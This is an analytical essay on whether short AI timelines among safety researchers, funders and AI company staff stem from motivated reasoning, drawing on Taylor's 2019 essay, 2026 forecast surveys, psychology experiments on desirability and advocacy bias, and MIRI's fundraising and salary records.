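# Motivated Reasoning and Short AI Timelines among Safety Researchers, Funders and AI Company Staff

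## The claim that short timelines are believed because they pay

Many people who expect very capable AI to arrive soon benefit when others believe them, and some benefit from believing it themselves. Critics have argued since at least 2019 that this benefit explains the belief. They make this charge against AI safety researchers, the foundations and donors who fund their work, and the staff of AI companies. The milestone in dispute is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters' definitions differ in ways that matter.

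A "timeline" in this debate is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI milestone arrives. A short timeline puts much of the probability on the next few years. Forecasters tend to quote a single year, most often the median, the date by which they give a 50% chance. Others quote the mode, the single most likely year. The two can differ noticeably. At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, described his timeline for human-level AGI as a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode. On Legg's timeline, 2025 was therefore the most likely year for AGI, but AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2025.

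Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence, usually unknowingly, to favor a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. Company staff have the most obvious reason to want an early date, because many of them hold shares, and a company on the verge of AGI is worth more than one that is decades away. Safety researchers depend on donations and grants, which are easier to raise for an emergency than for a problem expected in the 2060s, and they work among colleagues who mostly share the urgency. Funders are an odder case, since they spend money instead of earning it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, have published forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A near date might benefit a funder by making the grants it has already made look wise.

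Only some of these gains depend on convincing other people. A share price rises only if investors believe the forecast, whatever employees privately think, so employees who own shares have a reason to exaggerate. The feeling of doing the most important job in history depends on the researcher's own belief, which gives researchers a reason to believe the forecast even if it is wrong.

### Taylor's charge and Alexander's reply

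Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in Berkeley, made this case in a 2019 essay, "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor starts with an unnamed AI organisation which held that AGI would probably come within 20 years, and that it had to keep many of its reasons secret because publishing them would bring AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's admired this as a very good lie that nobody could disprove.

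The essay's main argument is that the need for funding puts steady pressure on AI project leaders to predict that AGI is near. A leader who asks for a large sum must claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is near. Taylor's example is the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros. Fear of rivals adds to the pressure. When Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a large programme of its own. Ten years later, as the Japanese effort fizzled out, the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the threat to get more government money. Taylor saw similar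 reasoning in safety circles, in the argument that someone careless will build AGI soon, so the careful people must get there first.

Taylor's remaining evidence concerned how the field treats its critics. After Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in 1965, colleagues at MIT would not be seen having lunch with him. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about deep learning in 2018, prominent researchers answered that he had offered no alternative. Taylor argued that if the field listens only to critics who bring their own plan for building AGI, every criticism it listens to adds another account of how AGI might arrive.

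Despite using the word "scam", Taylor denied that most of the people involved were consciously lying. Taylor instead blamed deception that people hide from their own attention, such as motivated reasoning. Taylor also did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away, and admitted that the essay would have been quite different, or would not have been written, if the technical arguments for early AGI had seemed any good.

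The cases are uneven as evidence. The Fifth Generation episode is the strongest, because it includes testimony, though anonymous and second-hand, that people inflated a claim to raise money. The Human Brain Project shows that an overconfident forecast and a huge grant can go together, but not whether Markram would have been less confident without the prospect of a grant. The material on Marcus is the weakest. Several readers on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work, pointed out that the researchers who had snapped at Marcus were telling the public that AGI was far away, including Yann LeCun, who had said so repeatedly. Taylor added a note that accepted that some of Marcus's critics promoted long timelines and claimed only that their way of arguing helped sustain the story of early AGI.

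Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*, made the most damaging reply. He thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A capable essayist can find three or four suggestive anecdotes about almost any field, biased or not, so such anecdotes are very weak evidence of bias. Alexander also noted that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, which the business examples did not cover. As a better method, he suggested listing the pressures in both directions and comparing them, for instance by surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

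Taylor answered that no one could honestly write an equally compelling essay for the other side. Courts hear one side's case at a time, and some cases are stronger than others. Taylor granted that there was also a pull towards mainstream opinion, which in 2019 meant medium or long timelines, but held that the existence of one distortion doesn't mean it cancels another. That is fair, but Alexander's point still stands because Taylor never measured the pull towards later dates. Another commenter repaired part of the argument by observing that nonprofits and universities sell advice, and that a very dangerous technology helps them promote it.

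Six years later, a commenter returned to the original thread to say they had badly underrated AI's practical effects, and that AI's boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been directionally correct in 2019. This concession covers AI's importance in general, but the forecasts Taylor attacked are still open. By Taylor's figure, 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, which gives them until 2029, and the secretive organisation's forecast runs to 2039.

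### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The earliest dates come from company leaders. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports odds that Legg gave in an interview. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Among safety researchers, the AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, which it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly closer.

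Outside panels forecast AGI decades later than people with short timelines do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

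Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, to which both groups gave 80%. Multiplying through gives the experts roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and pushes their unconditional median to somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians of two separate questions need not belong to the same person.)

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Legg's minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which may be later than when the system first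 exists.

Most of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive rather than how it is defined. Legg's own scale gives a rough estimate of how much the definition matters. In the same interview, as The Decoder summarises it, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories, and is arguably a harder target than the panel's. Counting from 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034, still 16 to 19 years before the expert median. Hassabis also defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" for it is whether a system that knows only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. Even by that demanding standard, he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

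### Four explanations of the same forecast

Suppose nearly everyone in a group says AGI is coming soon. They may have good evidence, perhaps better than outsiders have, since company staff see unreleased systems. They may be reasoning from motive in the way Taylor described. They may be doing strategic reporting, which means stating a forecast they don't hold because it is useful to do so. Or the cause may be self-selection, where people who already expected AGI soon were the ones who joined the group or stayed in it.

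All four can operate at once, even in one person, but they lead to different expectations about things an outsider can sometimes observe.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Revisions | Private and public statements | Before and after joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | Events arrive about when forecast, with misses on both sides | Dates move both ways as news comes in | They agree | Dates shorten when a person learns the evidence, whether or not that person joins |
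| Motivated reasoning | Events arrive later than forecast, on average | Welcome news moves dates quickly, unwelcome news slowly | They agree | Dates shorten once the person has a stake |
| Strategic reporting | Public forecasts do worse than private ones | Public dates follow the audience and the occasion | Private dates are later | Public statements change, private belief does not |
| Self-selection | No prediction, since the early believers may have been right or wrong | No particular pattern, though people whose dates lengthen may leave | They agree | Dates were already short and stay so |

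The accuracy of past forecasts is substantial evidence about bias, but it is limited because AI forecasts made in the same years all depend on the same run of events. If progress happens to be fast, everyone with a bias towards early dates will look wise, so a hundred such forecasters supply much less than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

Revisions to forecasts can help reveal bias because a forecaster who uses evidence well should not expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average. Dates that slip later year after year suggest that the forecaster was leaning early. Some slippage is normal even without bias, because each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest part of the distribution and pushes the median back. Recent revisions have gone in both directions. Among the forecasters followed in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), only Benjamin Todd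 moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. A constant motive would not by itself produce that reversal, though it could still have made every one of those dates a few years too early.

Comparing people's private and public statements can expose strategic reporting but almost nothing else, because someone engaged in motivated reasoning says the same thing in private. Secrecy about reasons, Taylor's original complaint, makes the comparison harder. As a partial remedy, one reader of the essay suggested that forecasters publish their whole distribution and state what share of it rests on arguments too sensitive to disclose. Outsiders still could not check those arguments, but they would know how much of the forecast they were taking on trust.

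The best way to tell self-selection from motivated reasoning is to look at what people believed before they joined an AI company, and Legg's earlier beliefs are on record. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. The dates he gives now are close to those. Owning DeepMind shares cannot explain a forecast he made before the company existed. But he already had a stake in the subject in 2009, having written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Superintelligence*, and one founder cannot represent thousands of employees.

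### Why a motive does not show an error

Someone who benefits from believing in short timelines may still be right, just as a roofer who wants work may be right that a roof leaks. To show that the motive caused a mistake, a critic has to show that it changed the forecast and that the change made the forecast less accurate. The motive might even improve the forecast of someone who would otherwise be too cautious and predict too late a date. The belief can also create the motive, as when a person buys shares in an AI company because they expect AGI soon.

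If it were proved that an AI company's staff predict AGI soon entirely because of their motives, their prediction would no longer count as evidence, and a listener would have to judge the date on other grounds. For example, a listener might give AGI a 30% chance within ten years and then hear the staff all say it will come in that time. If the staff would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the listener's estimate should rise to about 66%. If a strong motive raised those figures to 95% and 80%, the estimate should rise only to about 34%. If the staff would say it whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall below 30% only if the staff were likelier to say this when it was false than when it was true, and a wish for money or importance gives no obvious reason for that.

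## What experiments show about wanting a conclusion and forecasting it

Psychologists can test whether a motive changes beliefs by creating the motive themselves. They randomly assign people a side to argue, or a prize they will win if some event happens, and then ask what they expect. Because the assignment is random, a systematic difference between the groups' answers must come from the side or the prize. Observation outside the laboratory seldom settles the question, because people mostly choose their own employers and causes.

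### How a wish affects a judgement

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed a large body of research on how motives affect reasoning and proposed an explanation. On this account, people try to justify the conclusion they want well enough to persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept it only if they succeed. They feel objective because they don't notice that their wish influenced which facts they used.

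Wanting a conclusion may first affect reasoning by slanting the question people ask. Someone who would like to be outgoing asks "Am I outgoing?" and then, as people testing an idea tend to do, looks for examples that fit. In experiments that Kunda ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong, people led to see introversion as desirable recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster, than people led to see extraversion as desirable. Their actual histories still limited the effect, and extraverts rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised.

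People also judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. Arie Kruglanski, another psychologist, adds that motives can affect when people stop thinking, because they keep considering alternatives while they dislike the answer and "freeze" once it suits them.

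A forecaster who wants AGI to be near might, in good faith, accept a high exam score at face value, look for flaws in a study that found little effect on productivity, and stop adjusting their forecast once the median reached a year they liked. A forecaster who wants AGI to be far away could instead look for flaws in the exam result and accept the productivity study.

The date of AGI leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning. Kunda describes work by David Dunning and colleagues showing that people rate themselves above average more readily on traits with several possible meanings, and less so when the experimenter supplies a definition. "AGI" is at least as open to interpretation as "sensitivity", one of Kunda's examples. The evidence about AI progress is also mixed enough to support a reasonable case for many different years.

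The time until a forecast can be checked also matters. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, suggest that wishes distort a judgement less when people expect someone to check it. Nobody will be able to check most AGI forecasts for years. But the expectation of being checked should limit bias more in short timelines than in long ones, since someone who predicts AGI by 2028 will face the result in about two years, while someone who predicts 2060 may never face it. A loose definition of AGI weakens this effect for both, because they can always dispute whether AGI has arrived.

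### Arguing for a side

A safety researcher who raises money by warning about AGI is in roughly the position of an advocate, because both gain when other people accept their case. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) studied 98 business students in a mock lawsuit. They all read the same 27 pages about a road accident, over which the plaintiff was suing the defendant for $100,000. Each student was randomly assigned one of the two roles. The students then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, with money or course marks for a close guess, and tried to settle with an opponent.

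In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The judge had awarded $30,560, so the gap was about 70% of the actual award. The students probably did not misreport their guesses strategically, since they gained from guessing well.

An earlier experiment on the same lawsuit traced the bias to the way people read the file. As Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some participants learned their role before they opened the file, while others read it and predicted the award first. Those who knew their role from the start more often failed to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely the same results. This fits Kunda's account well, because wanting one side to win can't affect how people read the evidence if they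 have already read and weighed it.

Advocates can become biased without money at stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two leading American law schools stage a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, then asked them in an anonymous survey who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. The one class that had known for five days was, if anything, less biased, though it had also read different materials.

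Experienced professionals show the same tendency. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, psychological experts given identical facts assign a criminal defendant a higher risk score when they believe the prosecution hired them than when they believe the defence did.

Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this. In other experiments, people stayed biased after giving up the role, when they no longer had any reason to favour their old side. They may have fitted the facts into a coherent story while in the role and then kept believing it. If so, people who have spent years arguing for short timelines could be biased towards early dates without having any motive to be, and changing how they are paid would not remove the bias. Taylor would then be wrong about the cause of the bias but could still be right that it exists.

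### Wanting the event to happen

Company employees who own shares stand to gain from AGI itself, so a different set of experiments is relevant to them. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed 17 reports of studies in which experimenters controlled how much people wanted an outcome they could not influence. The most common design used a deck of cards. Participants would win or lose money or points if a marked card came up, and they said beforehand whether they expected one.

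People were more likely to predict the card they wanted when making these yes-or-no predictions. Across 12 samples with 841 people, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't, which is about the difference between 40% and 60% of people predicting it. When the experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead, wanting the outcome had almost no effect, averaging a hundredth of a standard deviation over nine samples.

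The likely reason is that people who know half the cards are marked simply report a 50% probability. When they have to predict a single card, they have nothing else to go on, so they choose the outcome they want. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues later found support for this "biased guessing" explanation in *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010). It suggests that wishes may shift an AI forecaster's prediction of a single year more easily than a full probability distribution. However, the card players could work out the probabilities from the deck, and no one can do that for AGI.

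Experiments on less artificial events are a better guide, but Krizan and Windschitl found only seven. In the five with a calculable effect, covering 409 people, wanting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect, though the results varied greatly. Paul Price divided people into two arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and each team rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. In an experiment by William Klein, participants would win $15 if a particular contestant won an estimation game. The prize made them more optimistic only if they had first learned the result of an early round. They needed some evidence to interpret before the wish could affect their forecasts, much as Kunda's account implies.

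In the experiment closest to a professional forecaster's situation, wanting an outcome had no apparent effect on forecasts. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu asked people for the probability that the Dow Jones index would move by 20 points or more in a week. Some participants would receive a ticket for a $75 lottery if it did, and others if it did not. The most accurate participant would receive $20. The two groups gave similar probabilities. In an earlier experiment with hypothetical contests, the same lottery ticket had shifted estimates slightly.

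Krizan and Windschitl therefore called the evidence that desires bias expectations "surprisingly thin". They left out surveys that compare people's preferences with their predictions, which make the link look far stronger but cannot show what caused it. Before the 1932 American election, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Voters may have backed Roosevelt partly because he looked likely to win, or liked him for the same qualities that made them expect his victory. Similarly, a survey showing that AI company staff both want AGI and expect it soon would not show that the desire caused the expectation.

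Some later evidence favours a stronger effect. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed football fans through a season. According to the summary quoted by Bownds (2011), the fans judged the results they wanted to be more likely, across four separate tests and with many other variables controlled. Because fans choose their teams, this is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment that assigns prizes at random. But a fan's attachment to a team is much more like a person's attachment to a career in AI than an interest in winning a random prize is.

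### What reduces the bias

Rewards for accuracy do not reliably remove the bias. In the card experiments, the odds ratio was 2.09 when people were told or paid to be accurate and 2.31 when they were not. That difference could easily be due to chance, though Krizan and Windschitl warn that there were too few studies to rule out a real one. Dean Pruitt and Robert Hoge asked people for the probability that a light would flash. Wanting the flash had an effect of 0.55 standard deviations without a cash reward for accuracy and 0.35 with one, which was not statistically significant. Comments from Bar-Hillel and Budescu's participants suggested that the $20 prize might have suppressed a bias in forecasts of the Dow. The mock litigants also had rewards for accuracy, but their estimates still differed by $21,783.

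Telling people about the bias did almost nothing to reduce it in these experiments. Spamann reminded half the students in two of the classes that they were now answering as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect on their predictions. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues warned litigants about the bias, and the litigants expected their opponents to show it but apparently thought they were immune themselves.

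Asking people to argue against their own side works much better. In *Creating Convergence*, half the students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The instructions also mentioned that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, so some students may have adjusted their guesses to please the experimenters. But that warning alone had failed before, and other researchers got similar results on a different subject. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that people judged research on capital punishment more harshly when it contradicted their views, even after being asked to be objective. They stopped when asked how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result. AI forecasters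 could easily ask themselves the same question about each new benchmark score.

In the laboratory, experimenters can blind participants by telling them their stake only after they have made an estimate. This is much harder to do with forecasters who already know who pays them, though the AI Futures Project has attempted a version of it.

Evidence is mixed on whether scoring forecasts reduces wishful thinking. Massey's football fans were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks. Massey and his co-authors had suggested that experience teaches people to tell likely wins from unlikely ones, but also gives them more ways to justify the prediction they want. Philip Tetlock found that people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. His participants had no preferred answer, so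 the finding may not hold for people who do. If it does, scoring old AI forecasts will do little to improve the reasoning of the people who made them, but forecasters who expect a score from the outset may read the evidence more carefully.

### Money, hope, fear and the wish to have been right

A person who expects AGI to be dangerous may have conflicting motives. Most of the people Taylor accused have a financial motive to forecast an early date. But people who fear AGI would like the world to have more time, so ordinary wishful thinking should make their forecasts too late. It should make forecasts too early only among people who look forward to AGI, and even they may have expected it soon before they wanted it. In a 1960 experiment, William McGuire persuaded people that an event was likely, and they came to see it as more desirable.

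Fear of AGI could make a forecast earlier or later. Kunda's caffeine drinkers doubted evidence that threatened them, and a safety researcher who reacted the same way would find reasons to think AGI was distant. But Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may avoid calling a good outcome likely because they fear disappointment. Someone who dreads AGI and reacted this way would avoid calling a late date likely.

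People who want to have been right tend to favour what they have already said. Kunda suggests that giving up a long-held belief can be as unpleasant as accepting bad news. This would lead a researcher who has warned for years about early AGI to keep forecasting an early date, and a professor who has called it hype to keep forecasting a late one. Saying something can also help make a person believe it. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to describe a dull task as "very enjoyable". These people later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, when they would otherwise have rated it about −0.45. Later work found that such shifts happen when people choose to speak and can foresee that what they say may cause harm. People who state a timeline for strategic reasons could therefore come to believe it sincerely, at least partly.

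No experiment has tested forecasters in whom these motives conflict. Still, arguing for a side had larger and more consistent effects than wanting an event to happen. That is some reason to expect a full-time advocate of short timelines to lean toward early dates on balance, even if they dread being right.

### From the laboratory to AI forecasters

The charge of motivated reasoning should be taken seriously, because experiments show that intelligent people can become biased within an hour, over trivial stakes and without noticing. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how values affect the perception of risk, says that goals can influence slow, systematic thought as well as snap judgements, and that this sometimes happens to expert scientists too.

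The size of the effect in these experiments can't be used to estimate the bias in AI timelines, because a $21,783 gap in a mock lawsuit doesn't convert into years of error about AGI. Careers and fortunes are far larger stakes than a lottery ticket, but a reputation for accuracy is also worth more than a $20 prize. The experiments also don't identify who is wrong. Spamann notes that when two randomly chosen groups disagree, at least one must be biased, but it could be either. AI forecasters did not join their groups at random, so a gap between company staff and outsiders is weaker evidence of bias than a gap between the groups of law students.

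Company staff also have some control over the outcome, a situation that Krizan and Windschitl deliberately excluded. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder and so has a better chance. Similarly, an engineer who wants AGI soon may be right to expect it sooner if enough colleagues share the wish and work on it.

None of these experiments used AI forecasters as participants, but a direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give forecasters the same file of evidence and randomly assign each to draft a funding appeal for either an organisation that expects AGI by 2030 or one that expects it after 2060. Half of each group would learn their assignment only after forecasting a date for AGI. Comparing the dates would show how much knowing the assignment had affected forecasters' reading of the file. However, the test would measure the effect of an afternoon's advocacy, while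 the people Taylor accused have been making their case for years.

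## How urgency helps safety organisations raise money

Short timelines help safety groups raise money mostly because they increase the expected value of the groups' projects. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible has to estimate this value, which is the chance that AGI arrives while a project's work still matters, multiplied by how much good the work would do in that case.

Suppose a research group asks two donors for $1 million each. Both think its work would do $50 million worth of good if AGI arrives between three and ten years from now. They expect it to do no good if AGI arrives sooner, because the research won't be ready, or later, because other people will have done it anyway. A donor who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that window values the project at $5 million, while one who thinks the chance is 40% values the same research at $20 million. If $1 million would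 do $10 million worth of good at a malaria charity, the first donor gives the group nothing and the second gives it the full amount.

The gain becomes a loss when AGI is too close. The table also includes a protest campaign that can start immediately and would do $20 million worth of good if AGI arrives at any time in the next ten years. All the figures are invented.

| Donor's forecast | AGI within 3 years | AGI in 3 to 10 years | Later or never | Value of research | Value of campaign |
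|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5% | 10% | 85% | $5 million | $3 million |
| Short | 20% | 40% | 40% | $20 million | $12 million |
| Very short | 70% | 20% | 10% | $10 million | $18 million |

The research loses half its value when the donor moves from a short timeline to a very short one, because AGI will probably arrive before anyone can use the results. A training programme that needs years to produce its first researchers would suffer more. People who run slow projects therefore have a reason to say "soon, but not too soon", while campaigners can gain from an even earlier date. (A donor may also have good reasons to give early scenarios extra weight without thinking them any likelier.)

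### What Taylor's precedents promised and delivered

Taylor's historical cases are about builders who raised money with an ambitious promise. Henry Markram predicted a simulated brain at a TED conference in Oxford in 2009, and said that if he succeeded he would send a hologram to talk to the TED audience, according to Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019). The Human Brain Project started in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion. It received €607 million, €406 million of it from the European Union, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Taylor's figure of €1.3 billion is more than double the total it received. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole brain.

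Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told the magazine that the project might not have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". This is one outsider's opinion, but Taylor's argument depends on this causal claim.

The project looks much better against its formal objective, which was to build shared computing infrastructure for brain research. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) credits it with more than 3,000 publications, a detailed brain atlas and a research platform with thousands of users. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. The European Commission funded the project and commissioned the assessment, so a favourable verdict is unsurprising. Still, the assessment suggests how an overconfident date can help a project. The date attracts attention, while the official objectives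 are more modest and can be met after the date has passed.

Japan's Fifth Generation project went similarly. In 1982 Japan announced a multibillion-dollar effort to build a machine that would "think, talk and respond to voice commands", as the *Los Angeles Times* (1989) described it. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, 1993). The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who reviewed the results at the end, thought the project had reached its technological goals, but that its applications had not shown its approach, logic programming, to be better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on developing the applications in an artificial setting (Shapiro, 1992). The *New York Times* was harsher, reporting that the project had missed many of its goals and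 that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The government offered the software free to anyone.

Neither case closely matches a nonprofit that wants AI slowed down. Markram asked for money to build something and said when it would be ready, whereas a safety group says when other people will build something and asks for money to prepare for it or prevent it. It is also harder to hold a safety group to its forecast. Markram had plainly missed his date when 2019 came without a simulated brain, but if 2030 comes without AGI, a group that campaigned for a slowdown can say that the slowdown worked.

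Safety organisations resemble the Americans who responded to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project more than the Japanese who ran it. Those Americans also raised money by warning about someone else's project, and some of their colleagues later said they had overstated the threat. But they used the money to build more computers. Safety groups that raise a similar alarm risk getting the same response.

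### What safety groups have told donors

The best-documented recent appeal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor's former employer. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The appeal, MIRI (2025), gave no date for AGI but said "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity". A real appeal is unlikely to come much closer to saying "soon, but not too soon". It relied mostly on how bad the outcome would be, quoting a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. In the donor's calculation, the appeal mainly raised the second number, the good MIRI's work might do, rather than the chance of an early arrival.

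*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI's profile on the donation site Every.org, describes its researchers as "relatively agnostic" about how far off smarter-than-human AI is. But the fundraiser "Prevent Artificial Life", listed on the same page, warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction "within the next decade".

The December appeal raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These gifts total about $16.3 million, roughly two years of MIRI's planned spending.

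The matching offer's 31 December deadline clearly helped, though it had nothing to do with AGI timelines. About 71% of the $1.8 million arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the 31st.

It is harder to say whether fear of AGI brought in the rest. MIRI's earlier windfall came in 2020 and 2021, before it turned to public warnings, and MIRI says donors with cryptocurrency fortunes have given heavily in boom years. MIRI's tax filing, *Form 990* (2025), shows that contributions fell from $1.2 million in 2023 to $595,907 in 2024, which was after that turn. But MIRI was not trying hard to raise money then. It had planned a fundraiser for 2024 and found that it already had just over two years of reserves, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). Donors' wealth and MIRI's fundraising efforts both changed along with its message, so the totals don't show how much effect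 urgency had.

Other groups' appeals can be urgent for more ordinary reasons. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It said money would be unusually helpful then because it was midway through a hiring round and had more good applicants than it could afford to hire.

These sums are small for the field. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million and treats them as a sign of how urgency directs resources. Urgency may well have that effect, but a donor who sincerely expects AGI soon would give the same money, so the size of the grants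 can't show that anyone distorted a forecast to get them.

Urgency also helps any one group less than it helps the field as a whole. It may persuade a donor to prefer AI safety to malaria charities, but it strengthens the case for funding MIRI's rivals too. One commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a repost of the appeal, asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over the alternatives, and a short timeline is not a reason to do so.

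### MIRI's salaries and Mechanize's shares

The most personal version of the charge is about pay. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, published an essay attacking Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the online argument that followed, one reader accused the founders of motivated reasoning, since they will profit if AI development goes ahead. Another replied that the same logic applies to MIRI, which pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was low.

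MIRI's tax filing confirms the figures, listing $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares in 2024. MIRI spent $4.9 million of its $6.5 million budget on pay and benefits that year, and received about $4,000 less in contributions than it paid Yudkowsky. It could afford this because it still had $15.2 million in net assets at the end of the year, enough for more than two years of spending at that rate. So nobody's salary at MIRI in 2024 depended on alarming donors that year, though MIRI does need donors in the long run.

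Defenders answered that both men could earn as much elsewhere. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft. One commenter put the starting salary for a safety researcher at OpenAI at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares, and METR's top rate for a senior researcher at $450,000. A critic replied that these are salaries in a field where people treat superintelligence as imminent, and are far above what nearly any comparable research job pays. The comparison shows that Yudkowsky and Soares have little to gain financially by staying at MIRI instead of moving to an AI company. But the critic has a point, because OpenAI's salaries would probably fall as well if everyone decided AGI was 50 years away.

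In his own defence, Yudkowsky said he had already changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for a race to build advanced AI, that making it safe might be a separate problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would not succeed in time. Both changes made the outlook more alarming, so they are weak evidence of how donors would react to good news. He also described a gift of cryptocurrency from outside MIRI that was partly meant to let him change his mind without worrying about money, so at least one donor evidently took the financial incentive seriously.

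The order of events helps Yudkowsky more, because he was warning about AI long before his annual pay reached $600,000. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which collects tax filings, lists $2.4 million in pay over eleven annual returns. Nearly half of that came in 2023 and 2024, and the other nine years average about $138,000.

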